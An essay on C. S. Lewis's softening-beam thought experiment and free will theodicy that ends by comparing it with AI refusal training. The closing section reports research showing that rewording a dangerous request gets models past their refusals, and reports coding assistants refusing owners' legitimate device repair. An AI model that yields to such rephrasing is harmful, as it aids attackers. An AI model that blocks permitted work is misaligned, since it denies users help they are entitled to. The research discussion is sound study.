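# The softening beam: C. S. Lewis's thought experiment and tools that refuse to be used for harm

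## What did C. S. Lewis imagine, and what was it meant to show?

The softening beam is a thought experiment from C. S. Lewis's *The Problem of Pain* (1940). Lewis (1898–1963) was an Oxford scholar of medieval and Renaissance literature and one of the most widely read Christian writers in English. He asked readers to imagine a world in which God corrects every attempt at harm as it happens. A wooden beam goes soft when somebody swings it as a weapon, and the air will not carry the sound of a lie or an insult. He argued that nobody in such a world would have free will. He wanted to explain how a good God could leave wood hard even for murderers. Engineers have since built tools that prevent some harms in a similar way, such as cars that will not start for a drunk driver and AI models that decline dangerous requests, so the question now bears on design as well as theology.

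### The problem of evil and the free will defence

Lewis was working on what philosophers call the problem of evil. A good God would want his creatures to be happy, and an almighty God could make them so. They are not happy, so God seems to lack goodness, power, or both. Lewis stated the problem in much this form and conceded that it has no answer if "good" and "almighty" can have only their popular meanings.

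Moral evil is harm or wrong that comes from the choices of agents, such as murder or fraud. Philosophers usually treat earthquakes, disease and accidents separately. The free will defence, the best-known reply to the problem of evil, applies mainly to moral evil. It holds that God may permit wrongdoing because creatures cannot have morally significant freedom without the possibility of it. The British philosopher John Hick (1963) argued in *The Problem of Evil* that saying God should not have made beings who might sin amounts to saying that he should not have made people.

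In his 2000 article *C.S. Lewis, God and the Problem of Evil*, Antony Flew, then a well-known atheist, credited Lewis's book with developing what was later called the "free will defence". Versions of the idea go back at least to Augustine, and Lewis said in his preface that he believed he was restating old and orthodox doctrine.

J. L. Mackie, a famous critic of the defence, objected in 1955 that if a person can freely choose the good on one occasion, there is no contradiction in that person freely choosing it on every occasion, so God could have made people who are free and always go right. Hick quoted this objection at length and replied that people made with such a guarantee might be free in relation to one another, but not in relation to God. He compared them to a patient acting on a hypnotist's suggestions, who feels free even though the hypnotist has determined what he does. Flew raised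 a related difficulty against Lewis. If, as Aquinas taught, God sustains and causes every movement of the human will, it is hard to see how human misdeeds could fail to be God's doing too.

That dispute is about how God might have made people, while the softening beam is about how God might have managed everything around them. Someone who thinks Mackie lost the argument can still ask why God doesn't soften a beam when a person uses it as a weapon.

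### Why free people need hard wood

The beam comes late in the second chapter, which is about omnipotence. Lewis began the chapter by separating two kinds of impossibility. Most impossible things have an implied "unless". For example, he cannot see the street from his desk unless he goes up to the top floor. A self-contradiction has no "unless", so it is impossible even for God. God cannot give a creature free will and withhold it at the same time, because those words don't describe anything that could be done. As Lewis put it, "nonsense remains nonsense even when we talk it about God." He then had to show that a society of free people who cannot hurt one another might also be a contradiction, even though it sounds like a reasonable request.

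Lewis thought that a creature can be aware of itself as a self only in contrast with something that is not itself, and can choose only if there are things to choose between. At minimum, it might know only God and itself, and its only choice would be which to love more. Knowing other people requires more. If a neighbour's thoughts arrived in someone's mind exactly as her own do, she couldn't tell whose they were. Two minds therefore need a neutral medium that both can use to make signs, and matter provides one. For example, two people can talk because either can set up sound waves in the air, which belongs to neither.

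The medium must also have a fixed nature. If matter always changed to fit one man's wishes, that might suit him well enough while he was alone in the world. But a second person could do nothing there, since everything around her would change as he wished. She might not even be able to let him know she was there, because he would already control anything she could use as a signal. On this view, each person's freedom depends on matter that others cannot change just by wishing.

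But matter with a fixed nature cannot please everyone all the time. Fire warms a body at one distance and destroys it at another, and a road that runs downhill for one traveller runs uphill for someone coming the other way. Lewis did not think this was an evil in itself, because mild pain gives a useful warning and clashes of convenience give people occasions for courtesy and unselfishness. But free people can also respond to those clashes with hostility, and then the fixed nature of matter helps them do damage. Wood rigid enough to build with can also be used to hit a neighbour on the head. When people fight, Lewis added, the side with the better weapons, skill and numbers ordinarily wins, even if its cause is unjust.

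Much of this reasoning is older than Lewis's Christianity. *Something tremendously real*, Arend Smilde's notes on the book, traces key ideas in the chapter to a system of idealist metaphysics that Lewis worked out in the 1920s during a long dispute with his friend Owen Barfield. Lewis avoided the word "God" in that system. So although the chapter supports a Christian conclusion, a reader with no religious belief can judge its reasoning about minds and matter on its merits.

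### The beam, the air and the brain

God could seemingly avoid this problem by keeping matter fixed for every decent purpose and changing it only at the moment of abuse. Lewis allowed that people can perhaps conceive of a world where "a wooden beam became soft as grass when it was used as a weapon". He drew three conclusions from it, which differ considerably in strength.

Lewis first said that wrong actions would be impossible in such a world and that freedom of the will would therefore be void. This is his boldest claim and the one he supports least. He infers a limit on what people can will from a limit on what they can do, and an obvious reply is that the man with the beam still freely tries to do harm.

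Lewis next claimed that the principle would extend beyond wood and air to the brain, which is also matter. If God corrected matter whenever someone turned it to evil, brain tissue would fail to work whenever a person tried to form an evil thought. It is much easier to agree that free will would be gone in this case, at least the freedom to choose between good and evil. It is less clear why God would have to carry the principle that far. A God who cared only about injuries could soften beams used as weapons without interfering with thoughts. Lewis may have had a religious reason for not stopping at injuries, since he remarked earlier in the chapter that the least sin may be an incalculable evil, but he did not explain the connection.

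The remaining conclusion concerns everyone else. All the matter near a wicked man could change without warning, so a carpenter working beside him could not rely on the timber. This follows from the earlier argument about a shared and stable world and does not depend on any theory of the will, so it could be true even if the man with the beam kept his freedom.

Lewis believed in miracles, so he could not say that any interference with matter, however slight, ruins a world. He argued instead that miracles must be extremely rare, and compared them to concessions in chess, with the laws of nature as the rules. A player can give up a castle before the game, or let an opponent take back a careless move, and the two of them still have a game. If every move could be taken back, and the player's pieces vanished whenever the opponent disliked where they stood, there would be no game. The analogy works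 well for these two extremes, but it doesn't help with a world in which only a few kinds of harm fail. Such a world would fall somewhere between them, and Lewis never estimated how many concessions a player can make before there is no game left.

He also hedged the whole account twice. He warned that human reasoners often mistake the possible for the impossible, and in a footnote to the chapter, *Divine Omnipotence*, he gave the example of a good conjuring trick, which looks self-contradictory to an audience that lacks the relevant facts. After the chess analogy he repeated that he had given only a specimen of what the necessities of a world might be. His sentences about the beam sound much more certain. Still, the hedged account may be enough for his purpose. Anyone who claims that a good God and a suffering world contradict each other has to rule out every such specimen, so Lewis only has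 to produce one that nobody can rule out.

### Hick's paper knife

The article *God and the problem of evil* credits Hick with noticing that a merely possible reason for evil might not console a doubting believer. He therefore offered a positive reason, which he called soul-making. On this view, people begin immature and grow into moral and spiritual adults by dealing with real difficulties.

To support it, Hick imagined a world without suffering. In that world "the murderer's knife would turn to paper" and his bullets to thin air. A bank safe robbed of a million dollars would fill up again without causing inflation, and a child who fell from a height would float to the ground. Hick used the image again in *Evil and the God of Love* (1966) to answer David Hume, who had asked in the eighteenth century why God does not step in to prevent every ill.

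Like Lewis, Hick objected that the laws of nature would have to change constantly, with gravity operating at some times and not at others, so that nobody could do science. But while Lewis objected that people in such a world would not be free, Hick argued that they would never become good, because courage has no point without danger and generosity has none without people in need. If harming someone is essential to what "wrong" means, they could not even form the idea of a wrong action or a right one. Hick's world also removes accidents, while Lewis's God corrects only the abuse of free will.

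They also disagreed about what God could do. Hick granted that an omnipotent God could run the world the way Hume suggested, but thought it would be a very bad world for developing character. Lewis suspected that the request itself might be incoherent. Since hardship breaks some people and improves others, Hick (1966), in *Evil and the Infinite Future Good*, relied on a life after death in which every person's growth is completed and the outcome justifies the suffering. If a reader rejects that afterlife, most of Hick's answer fails, but Lewis's beam argument is unaffected.

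Hume also made a milder proposal, that God might secretly prevent only the exceptional evils. Hick answered that evils are exceptional only by comparison with others. If God had removed Hitler in infancy, people would now be asking about Mussolini, and so on until nothing could go seriously wrong. This resembles Lewis's move from beams that soften when used as weapons to brains that cannot form evil thoughts, and it has a similar weakness. People might go on complaining, but that does not show that removing the worst evil would have done any damage.

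### Results, acts and thoughts

These examples prevent harm at different points between an intention and an injury. Hick's bank safe and the softened beam both block a result. The robber breaks in and leaves with the money, but no one loses anything. The man picks up the beam, aims and swings, but his neighbour is unhurt. The air that does not carry lies blocks an act, because a man whose words make no sound has not lied to anyone. The brain tissue that does not form an evil plan blocks a thought.

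The borders between these cases are not sharp, since one could say that the softened beam blocks the act of wounding but not the act of swinging. Still, the distinction shows where Lewis argued hastily. His statement that wrong actions would be impossible fits the silent air better than the soft beam, because swinging a beam at someone's head looks wrong whether or not the wood stays hard. Only the blocked thought clearly removes the ability to choose evil.

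Each kind of blocking also depends on God knowing what people intend. The same false sentence can be a lie, an honest mistake or a line in a play, and a beam swung at a man's head may be an attack or a defence against one.

### What a refusing tool is

A refusing tool is a product, program or service designed to stop working, or to decline, when it detects a prohibited use. Examples include a car that will not start for a drunk driver, an AI model that declines to help with a weapon, and a network that blocks forbidden content. These tools limit what people can do and bring about, but a driver whose car will not start can still want to drive.

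The most obvious difference between refusing tools and Lewis's God is that people make the tools. The companies and governments that decide what to prohibit have their own interests and can be wrong about what is harmful. The tools also cover few acts. When one car won't start, every other car and every beam in the street behaves as before, so a refusing tool is more like giving up one castle in chess than playing a game in which every move can be taken back.

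A sensor or a program also makes mistakes, because it has to work from signs of what someone is doing. It will sometimes block a harmless use or let a harmful one through. Lewis never had to consider such errors, like a beam softening while a builder is using it to hold up a roof.

Manufacturers can also publish a tool's rules in advance, such as how much alcohol on the breath will stop a car's engine, whereas the carpenter beside Lewis's wicked man has no warning of what the timber will do. A car that always follows an announced limit has a fixed nature, much as wood does, and people can plan around it. This is harder to say of a tool that responds to an estimate of its user's purpose, or of one whose makers keep the rules secret.

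## Are people still free if their attempts at harm always fail?

C. S. Lewis claimed that the softening beam would leave nobody with free will. Whether he was right depends partly on which freedom he meant. Freedom of will is the ability to form and choose one's own intentions, and freedom of action is the ability to carry them out. A prisoner who decides to walk home and finds his cell door locked lacks freedom of action, but he has still made up his own mind about where to go. The man whose beam goes soft in mid-swing seems to be in the same position, because he decided to hit his neighbour and did everything that this required of him.

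### Boër's coincidence miracles

In 1978 the philosopher Steven Boër used this difference to object to the free will defence. Frank Dilley's *Is the Free Will Defence Irrelevant?* (1982) summarises his proposal and calls it the "Boër reform". Boër conceded that free will might be valuable but denied that God had to allow any moral evil to preserve it, because God could let people choose freely and then use "coincidence miracles" to prevent the evil they intended. On this view, a person's will is free as long as she is free to try, and God doesn't make it less free by ensuring that she fails.

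The phrase "coincidence miracle" suggests something less noticeable than wood turning soft as grass. A gunman's pistol jams, or a poisoner's victim knocks over his tea, and onlookers blame luck. This would help with C. S. Lewis's worry about the carpenter who can't rely on his timber, since pistols jam and people spill tea even when matter behaves predictably.

Boër also asked for less than Mackie did. The people in Boër's scenario can choose as badly as they like, so Hick's comparison with a hypnotist's patient doesn't apply to his argument. If Boër was right, the free will defence explains why people try to kill but not why any of them succeed.

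People in Boër's world would still do wrong. In *Evil for freedom's sake?*, the American philosopher David Lewis (1993) pointed out that some wrongdoing has no victim. (He was no relation of C. S. Lewis, and he was an atheist, though he said he wished the free will defence some success.) A person might spend an hour silently composing a speech of abuse against God, which Christians would regard as wicked. An attempt to do harm is also still wrong when it fails. Boër's reform would remove the injuries that come from bad choices but not the choices themselves. If moral evil includes wrongs as well as harms, his God would have prevented only part of it.

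### What a Frankfurt case adds

In 1969 Harry Frankfurt attacked the principle that someone is responsible for an act only if he could have done otherwise. He used a kind of example that is now a standard way to test how much freedom responsibility requires. A man called Black wants Jones to do something and watches him, ready to make him do it if he shows any sign of deciding against it. Jones decides to do it for his own reasons, so Black does nothing. Jones could not have avoided the act, yet he seems fully responsible for it.

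*Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities* applies the example to John Wilkes Booth. Anyone who thinks Booth killed Abraham Lincoln freely would have no reason to change their mind on learning that someone like Black had been waiting nearby, ready to make him shoot if he wavered.

A God who softens beams also stands ready to intervene, but he interferes with less than Black would. Black would change what Jones does if Jones decided the wrong way, whereas God lets the decision go either way and would change only the wood. Suppose a man picks up a beam, thinks about hitting his neighbour with it, and puts it down because he is ashamed of himself. He never learns that the beam would have gone soft if he had swung it, and that his neighbour was never in danger. It is hard to see how a miracle that God didn't perform could have made the man's decision any less free.

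Many philosophers reject Frankfurt's conclusion, and supporters of the free will defence have a particular reason to be wary of it. Bishop (1993) noted in *Compatibilism and the Free Will Defence* that they tend to be libertarians, which here means people who believe that free actions exist but could not exist in a deterministic world. Libertarians often add that a free person must have had a real alternative. They can accept the example of the ashamed man without accepting Frankfurt's conclusion, because the man had a real alternative. He could have decided to swing the beam, and nothing would have interfered with that decision.

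So the mere readiness to prevent harm does not undermine free will. But the example works so well because God never has to act in it. In C. S. Lewis's world, God softens a beam every time somebody swings one at a neighbour, and people can see it happen.

### Murder and attempted murder

Mawson (2004), in *The possibility of a free-will defence for the problem of natural evil*, agreed with C. S. Lewis on a narrower point. He argued that people would not be free to murder one another if God frustrated every attempt, for instance by turning the knife into harmless jelly before it reached the victim. He thought one could easily make the same point about every other evil action.

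Mawson is right about murder, but partly because of what the word means. Murder requires a death, so nobody is free to commit it where knives always turn to jelly. Boër could agree, but he would say that Mawson has described a loss of freedom of action, and that the free will defence was supposed to be about the will. The point is also harder to extend to every evil action than Mawson suggests, because attempted murder is evil too, and people can still commit it with a knife that turns to jelly.

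Ordinary moral judgement already distinguishes people's choices from the results. *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities* gives the case of two people who choose to drink and drive, only one of whom has a fatal accident. The other driver made the same choice just as freely, but was luckier. Boër's God would make every would-be killer lucky in that way. One can say that both drivers chose freely without settling whether luck should also reduce the blame.

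### One soft beam and a world full of them

The answer changes when people learn that their attempts will fail. Suppose first that only one beam ever goes soft. The man who swings it is astonished, because he had every reason to think that wood is hard. He fully intended to injure his neighbour, and the later failure doesn't change that. He could try again tomorrow with a brick.

Suppose that every such attempt, with beams or anything else, has failed for as long as anyone can remember, and that everybody knows it. It isn't clear what the man could be trying to do when he picks up the beam. The philosopher A. A. Howsepian has argued that a rational agent cannot intend to do something she knows is impossible. Cowan (2021), in *Let's Play GOLF!*, quotes this principle to dispute Howsepian's use of it, but the principle itself is plausible. Someone who knows she can't jump over a house may wish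 she could, and may even jump up and down, but she can't intend to jump over it.

Mawson proposed a similar condition for harm in particular. A person can intend to harm someone by doing something only if he thinks it is at least slightly more likely to harm her than to benefit her. Mawson imagined a man who wants to kill a woman in a world where boulders can kill people and flowers can't. The man can choose to carry out his wish by pushing a boulder down a mountainside at her, but not by waving a flower. Someone who knows all about softening beams is in the same position with every weapon as this man is with the flower, because he knows it won't work.

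People who can never do harm will eventually learn that they can't, and then they can no longer seriously intend it. This is a better argument for C. S. Lewis's position than the one he wrote down. William Hasker made much the same argument in *James Sterba's New Argument from Evil* (2020) about a God who prevents the serious consequences of every immoral act. He argued that people would surely notice that such acts never achieve their purpose, and would then be unable to make that sort of choice. He added that they would also lose much of their motivation to protect one another, since they could count on God to do it.

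The argument has limits. It works only if people are nearly certain that their attempts will fail, because Mawson's condition requires only a slightly raised chance of harm. Somebody who suspects that one beam in a million stays hard can still swing in the hope that this is the one. Mawson also observed that people can intend to fly without knowing that anything has ever flown. Howsepian's principle is about rational agents, and people in a rage are often not rational.

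Even if everybody were certain and calm, people would lose only the ability to intend injury, not their whole will. Mawson thought it important to distinguish between wishing for harm, deciding to act on the wish, and acting on it. A man who knows that his beam will soften can no longer decide to break his neighbour's skull with it, but he can still wish that somebody would. He can be pleased to hear that the neighbour has fallen off a ladder. Nothing in the example of the beam stops him from standing by while the neighbour drowns. "Void" is too strong a word for a freedom that still includes all this, though a person who can no longer intend any injury has lost much more than Boër allowed.

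Another question is how people in such a world would know what harm is. Mawson quotes an argument from Richard Swinburne, a British philosopher of religion, that people can learn to harm one another only if some harm happens without anyone intending it. The first person to murder with cyanide, for example, could have known what it would do only because other people had taken it by accident. This is not a problem in C. S. Lewis's world, because accidents still happen there. People would know that a falling beam can kill. They would also know that nobody can use a beam to kill on purpose, so they would have more reason to fear careless neighbours than murderous ones.

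Swinburne's argument could also help explain why Hick thought people in his accident-free world would have no idea of a wrong action. Mawson was not convinced by the argument. He thought God could give people, from birth, the concept of harm and some beliefs about what causes it, and that a determined poisoner could find out the rest by trial and error.

### Could God hide the failures?

Boër could reply that people need never find out that their attempts at harm always fail, which may be why he wanted his miracles to look like coincidences. David Lewis suggested that God could put each free creature in what he called a playpen, where nothing they did would have a victim. God could have prevented any harm from the evil that Stalin freely did, without Stalin knowing. The playpen need not have changed Stalin's character or choices.

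One hidden playpen is fairly easy to imagine, but a whole world of them would be much harder to hide. Suppose that an ordinary attempt at murder fails half the time. Twenty failures in a row would then happen by chance roughly once in a million times, and any police force would notice the pattern long before it had twenty thousand cases. Jamming pistols and spilling tea would not be enough to keep the secret, so God would also have to make murderers believe they had succeeded. Stalin, for example, would need to see reports of deaths that had not happened, and he could never meet a supposedly dead man in the street.

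C. S. Lewis's argument that people need a shared world in order to know one another also applies to Stalin's playpen. If the prisoners were real people, God would have to stop them from telling anyone that they had come to no harm. If they were imitations, Stalin would live among puppets and have no real neighbours to treat well or badly. Either way, God would have to give up much of that shared world.

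Michael Coughlan first answered Boër in *Moral evil without consequences?* (1979). His *In Defence of Free Will Theodicy* (1987) argued that the case for calling the free will defence irrelevant cannot escape a dilemma. A world where attempts at harm always fail does seem to create one. If people discover this, they can no longer intend harm, and if they never discover it, God has to deceive them on an enormous scale. Boër could accept the deception and still hold that people have free will, because someone with false beliefs about the results of his actions can still act freely. But he would have to give up the idea that God makes only a few discreet adjustments, and Christians who believe that God does not lie could hardly agree with him.

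### Credit for holding back

In 1998 the philosopher Richard Schoenig compared four possible worlds, one of which is close to what Boër wanted. People in that world can will anything they like, but doing so never harms an innocent person. Schoenig conceded that people there would deserve no credit for restraint. This seems right at first, because a man who resists the temptation to hit his neighbour deserves some credit when he spares the neighbour an injury, but in this world the blow could not have landed anyway.

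Howsepian's principle leads to a similar result, as Cowan explains. To refrain from an act, a person must intend not to do it, and Howsepian thought that nobody can refrain from something she knows she could never have done. He also thought that refraining from evil is itself a good act. People who are able to do evil and don't will therefore perform more good acts than people who were never able to do it, and can become better people as a result.

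Cowan rejected this account of refraining. On his definition, a person refrains from an evil act if she understands that it is evil and chooses not to do it because she doesn't want to do evil. She needs no opinion about whether she could have done it. He also objected to counting good acts. Most orthodox Christians believe that Jesus was incapable of sin, and they would not accept that this made him less good than an ordinary person who could sin but holds back. People generally admire someone whose good character makes it easy to resist evil, and it would be odd to rank her below someone who barely manages it.

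Cowan wanted this argument to support his own alternative world, in which God creates creatures with libertarian freedom who understand evil but always find it repugnant, and so choose only among good options. He called this good oriented libertarian freedom and concluded that the free will defence fails because God could have created such creatures. Their choices need not be trivial. David Lewis gave the half-fictional example of a splendid painting that has slowly disappeared under dirt and, by luck, become splendid in a different way. Whoever decides whether to clean it will destroy something of great value either way, but neither choice is evil.

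Cowan's creatures are not much like people in a world of soft beams, because their goodness comes from what they want. Softening a beam doesn't change what anybody wants. A spiteful man who hurts no one because he can't is still spiteful, so he earns none of Cowan's praise for good character. He might earn a little credit if he refuses to swing the beam, even knowing that it will soften, because he thinks it shameful to treat a neighbour like that. On Cowan's definition, that would count as refraining. Schoenig may therefore have conceded slightly too much, since people in his world could still take some credit for declining to make a gesture of hatred, even though they couldn't take credit for sparing a victim.

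### Stopping only the worst

Critics of the free will defence need not claim that God should prevent all harm. In a 2019 book, the American philosopher James Sterba argued that anyone who is perfectly good will follow a principle, quoted by Hasker, of preventing the significant, and especially the horrendous, consequences of immoral actions whenever they can easily do so without violating anyone's rights. Human beings can seldom do this easily, so the principle requires fairly little of them, but an omnipotent God always could. Since horrendous consequences do occur, Sterba concluded that no omnipotent and perfectly good God exists.

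Like Boër, Sterba would have God intervene in the consequences of wrongdoing and leave the wrongdoer free to choose and to act. He also had an answer to the objection that people would notice. When people fail in their duty to prevent some evil, God would prevent only part of the harm. In Sterba's example, kidnappers seize a child in front of a bystander who could easily have stopped them but did not. God then arranges for the police to arrest the kidnappers before they injure or kill the child, who may still be badly frightened. Kidnappers would still have some reason to try, and bystanders some reason to step in, since things would go worse if they didn't.

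Hasker doubted that the example works. Kidnappings tend to happen fast, and a bystander who takes on armed men risks a great deal, so he probably couldn't stop one "easily". Hasker's main objection concerns the level at which harm becomes significant. If the child's remaining suffering is above that level, God has failed in his duty by permitting it. If it is below, people can expect God to deal with everything serious, so they have little reason to act themselves. Hasker compared the result to a "moral kindergarten", where children may quarrel over their toys but an adult steps in before anyone gets hurt. He thought even that comparison may be too kind, because children eventually leave a kindergarten and the people in Sterba's world never would.

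Hasker had a further objection that recalls C. S. Lewis on the fixed nature of matter. Sterba had said that nature would still be regular, because God would intervene consistently. Hasker agreed, but pointed out that these regularities would be extremely complicated. To predict whether a beam would stay hard, people would need to know the physical conditions and also a long list of moral facts about who was holding it and why. This would make science even more difficult than it already is.

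The strength of the kindergarten objection depends on which harms God would stop. If "significant" harm includes an ordinary burglary, Hasker's comparison seems fair. But a God who prevented only killing, torture and similarly grave harms would leave people able to cheat their business partners, betray their friends and neglect their parents. Most people never face a serious choice about whether to torture somebody, so they would still have nearly all the moral decisions they have now. They would know that murder always fails, and perhaps they could no longer intend it, but that gives no reason to think they couldn't intend a theft.

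### Whose freedom counts?

Supporters of the free will defence therefore need a reason why God should leave people the power to do terrible things in particular. Alvin Plantinga, the leading modern defender of the argument, had said that a person is significantly free when she is free to do or not do something morally wrong. This definition rules out trivial choices, such as which cereal to have for breakfast, but Stalin in his playpen still meets it. David Lewis argued that to explain the evil that really happens, the definition would also have to take account of how much depends on the choice. On this view, Stalin's freedom was so significant because the lives and happiness of millions depended on how he used it.

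Lewis applied this to the victims by imagining God answering a prayer from a prisoner in the Gulag, the Soviet system of labour camps. God refuses to release the prisoner because that would take the prisoner's fate out of Stalin's hands and make Stalin's choice between good and evil matter less. It would have been very good if Stalin had relented, but God will not step in just because Stalin didn't. Lewis rather thought this was neither absurd nor monstrous, although he was in two minds and found it uncomfortable.

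Swinburne has defended a position of this kind in earnest. He argues that people are really responsible for one another only if they can do each other serious harm as well as good. An elder brother looking after a younger one has not been trusted with much if their father watches every move and steps in at the first mistake. On this view, Boër's God and Sterba's God both keep the important decisions for themselves. But Swinburne's view of the people others are responsible for is troubling. He remarked that it was a great good for slaves that their lives were not useless, since their vulnerability made many free choices possible. Luis Oliveira reports in *Defending the Free Will Defense* that the philosopher Laura Ekstrom called comments like this morally repugnant, and he agrees with her.

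Schoenig's comparison of worlds shows the problem. He asked which world people would choose behind a veil of ignorance, a device made famous by the political philosopher John Rawls, in which people choose the arrangements they will live under without knowing who they will be. Someone who might turn out to be Stalin, a guard, or a prisoner under torture has an obvious reason to prefer the world where attempts to harm the innocent always fail. In the other world, the torturer gets whatever value there is in having such a momentous choice, while his victim suffers the consequences. A defender could reply that people behind the veil might also want lives with real responsibility, and might accept some danger to have them. That is believable for moderate dangers, but it is much harder to believe that they would accept a chance of being tortured so that somebody else's decision would matter more.

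Sterba, as quoted by Oliveira, argued that attackers exercise their freedom at the expense of their victims' freedom not to be assaulted, and that a just state restrains the attackers because the victims' freedom matters more. If God did the same, Sterba argued, he would reduce the evil in the world and increase the freedom that is worth having. Sterba concluded that the value of freedom cannot be God's reason for not intervening.

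Oliveira, who is not a theist, thought that this argument fails. He noted that Sterba and Plantinga use "significant freedom" for different things. Plantinga means the power and opportunity to choose between right and wrong. Sterba's freedom from assault is a kind of safety, and the lack of it is one of the evils that Plantinga had already weighed against the value of free choice. Giving that evil a new name makes people feel it more strongly, but Sterba hasn't identified any further evil to weigh.

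Oliveira's more important reply is that Plantinga's defence compares entire worlds, while Sterba and David Lewis both weigh one person's freedom to do wrong against the harm it caused. In the case of Stalin and his prisoners, the harm clearly matters more. But if God prevented one assault, people would face different situations afterwards and make different free choices, and the resulting world might be much worse. The same might be true of every other intervention. Coughlan made a related point in 1987, arguing that the free will defence needs good to outweigh evil only on the whole.

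This probably rescues the defence from the charge of outright contradiction, but Oliveira says only that Plantinga's main claims are possibly true, and himself believes they are false. David Lewis had already complained that bare possibility is too easy a standard. His example was the hypothesis that torture and despair are among the best things in life, and that a benevolent God gives some people torture and others joy. This is neither true nor plausible, but it would be an adequate defence if possibility were enough. Comparing whole worlds also gives us no reason for or against stopping a particular crime. A bystander who could prevent an assault has no idea what distant effects her help might have, but she has a very good idea of what will happen to the victim if she walks away.

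David Lewis ended his discussion of the playpen with this bystander's problem. If God was right to leave the prisoner in the Gulag for the sake of Stalin's freedom, he asked, why shouldn't people do as God does and leave victims to their fates? He thought two answers succeed. The first is that people have their own freedom to use well, and rescuing a victim is a good use of it. The second, which John Bishop suggested in conversation, is that a wrongdoer whom God always frustrated would be in too complete a playpen, but human beings protect one another so imperfectly that his freedom remains significant enough. Still, someone who bars a door against a murderer gives his freedom to kill no weight at all, rather than just less weight than the victim's life. Lewis could not explain why, if that freedom was valuable enough for God to respect.

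## How can a machine tell a harmful use from a harmless one?

God would have to know why somebody was swinging a beam before he could decide whether to soften it. Suppose a camera above a yard films a man bringing a beam down towards another man's head. He may be trying to kill the other man, or defending himself against a knife that is out of shot. The two may be actors rehearsing a fight, who have practised stopping the blow just short. Or he may be demolishing a rotten partition without noticing the other man behind it. The film could look the same in all four cases, because they differ in what the man intends, what he believes, and what happened before he picked up the beam.

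An engineer building such a beam would have only outward signs of the user's intent. More signs would help, such as a script on a chair suggesting a rehearsal or a threat overheard by a neighbour, but a man planning an assault could plant the script.

### Measuring a condition or judging a purpose

Engineers can sometimes avoid the question of purpose. A fixed-condition refusal depends on something measurable, such as the alcohol in a driver's breath. The sensor may misread the alcohol level, but the driver's reason for driving doesn't matter, because drunk driving is dangerous whatever the motive. No similar measurement of a beam separates assault from honest work. If beams went soft above a certain speed, they would hinder demolition workers as well as murderers.

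A judged refusal depends instead on an estimate of what the user wants to do and how harmful it would be. The main tools that refuse this way are large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. They receive requests in ordinary words, often with no reliable information about who typed them. Many of the difficult requests concern dual-use knowledge, which serves both legitimate and harmful purposes. *Claude and Codex refusals reshape who can repair devices* (Linford, 2026) relays a report by the news site 404 Media that two AI coding tools had begun refusing people who wanted to reverse-engineer devices they owned. Reverse-engineering a device's software can help its owner repair it, but the same knowledge can help an attacker break into other people's devices.

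OpenAI's researchers found that small changes of wording could decide such cases. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) gave the company's o3 model two versions of a question about igniting a small pyrotechnic charge from a distance, both asking for the same figures. The model answered one in full, apparently treating it as a technical exercise, and refused the other, which began by asking how to light the charge at a distance. Someone with a harmful purpose could therefore have got the figures by phrasing the question as an engineer would.

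### How a model learns to refuse

A language model first learns to continue text of every kind, and nothing yet stops it from continuing a set of instructions for making a poison. Companies then train it further to refuse harmful requests. In the method that Yuan and colleagues describe, OpenAI starts with a written policy for each category of risk, such as illicit wrongdoing or private information. Engineers attach the relevant policy to a user's request, instruct a model to consult it, and record the model's reasoning and answer. Another model checks the answers against the policy, and the engineers discard the unsafe ones. They then remove the policy from the request and train the new model to produce the same reasoning and answer without it, so that it learns the rules from the examples instead of looking them up each time.

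The next stage is reinforcement learning. The model produces answers, an automatic grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. OpenAI used to score an answer to a risky request by whether the model had correctly complied or refused. This taught the model to classify requests as acceptable or unacceptable, and it classified the two questions about the pyrotechnic charge differently.

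With its GPT-5 model in 2025, OpenAI switched to what it calls safe completions. During training, a grader gives each answer a safety score and a helpfulness score, both between 0 and 1, and multiplies them to get the reward. To use invented figures, detailed dangerous instructions might score 0 for safety and 1 for helpfulness, which gives a reward of 0. A curt refusal might score 1 for safety and 0.1 for helpfulness, which gives 0.1. A safe general answer might score 1 for safety and 0.6 for helpfulness, which gives 0.6, so training favors that kind of answer. The model can answer a harmless question directly, give general guidance on a restricted topic, or decline and suggest something else.

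OpenAI also changed its policy on wrongdoing to consider whether an answer would make a harmful act materially easier, rather than whether the user was looking for instructions. The model may therefore answer a question about how car thieves work with an overview of well-known methods but no detailed procedure. If a user says outright that he wants to blow up a building, the model should refuse to give even general information that it would give someone else.

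This makes the user's purpose matter less, which is sensible when nobody can observe it. The old approach risked giving an arsonist help meant for an engineer, but the new one is more likely to withhold that help from honest engineers. When the researchers asked GPT-5 the more technical of the two questions, it withheld the figures and recommended safety standards, the manufacturer's data and a licensed professional. A licensed professional would presumably have got the same answer.

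### Do partial answers work?

Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI, which developed the new approach, tested it against the old one on about 9,000 requests from ChatGPT users, all on safety-related topics. GPT-5 gave safe answers more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on dual-use requests and 10 on malicious ones. The two models differ in many other ways, so the researchers also trained a pair that differed only in their safety training. Human reviewers compared the pair's answers to 2,000 requests concerning illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the answers safe with the new training and 87% with the old, and they found the new model's answer more helpful in 53% of cases and the old model's in 30%. In this fairer comparison, most of the gain was in helpfulness.

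*OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) independently tested the same idea on 20 models from several companies. It used 115 sets of requests, each with a benign, a malicious and a dual-use version of the same task. The versions differed only in apparent intent, and the dual-use version could be read either way. The study also reworded each dual-use request four times without changing its meaning. On average, models answered all five wordings safely in 53% of the sets and all five unsafely in 21%. In the remaining 25%, whether the answer was safe depended on the wording. OpenAI's pair of questions was therefore not an isolated case, even after safe completions had come into use.

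Their results also cast doubt on general answers as a compromise. Graders judged 58% of general answers on the original risky topic unsafe, compared with 52% of direct answers. A general account of how thieves defeat alarms can still tell a reader where alarms are weak. Answers that first turned the request into a safer task, such as choosing a better alarm, were unsafe only 19% of the time. The figures suggest that leaving out the practical steps is not enough, though they don't prove that generality made the answers worse, because models may have kept their general answers for the riskier requests.

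Some models also gave unsafe answers to requests that they could identify as risky. The researchers took dual-use requests that a model had answered unsafely, showed them to the same model again without its answer, and asked what kind of response would be appropriate. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 often chose a limited answer or a refusal, although it had given unsafe details the first time, so better detection would not have fixed those cases.

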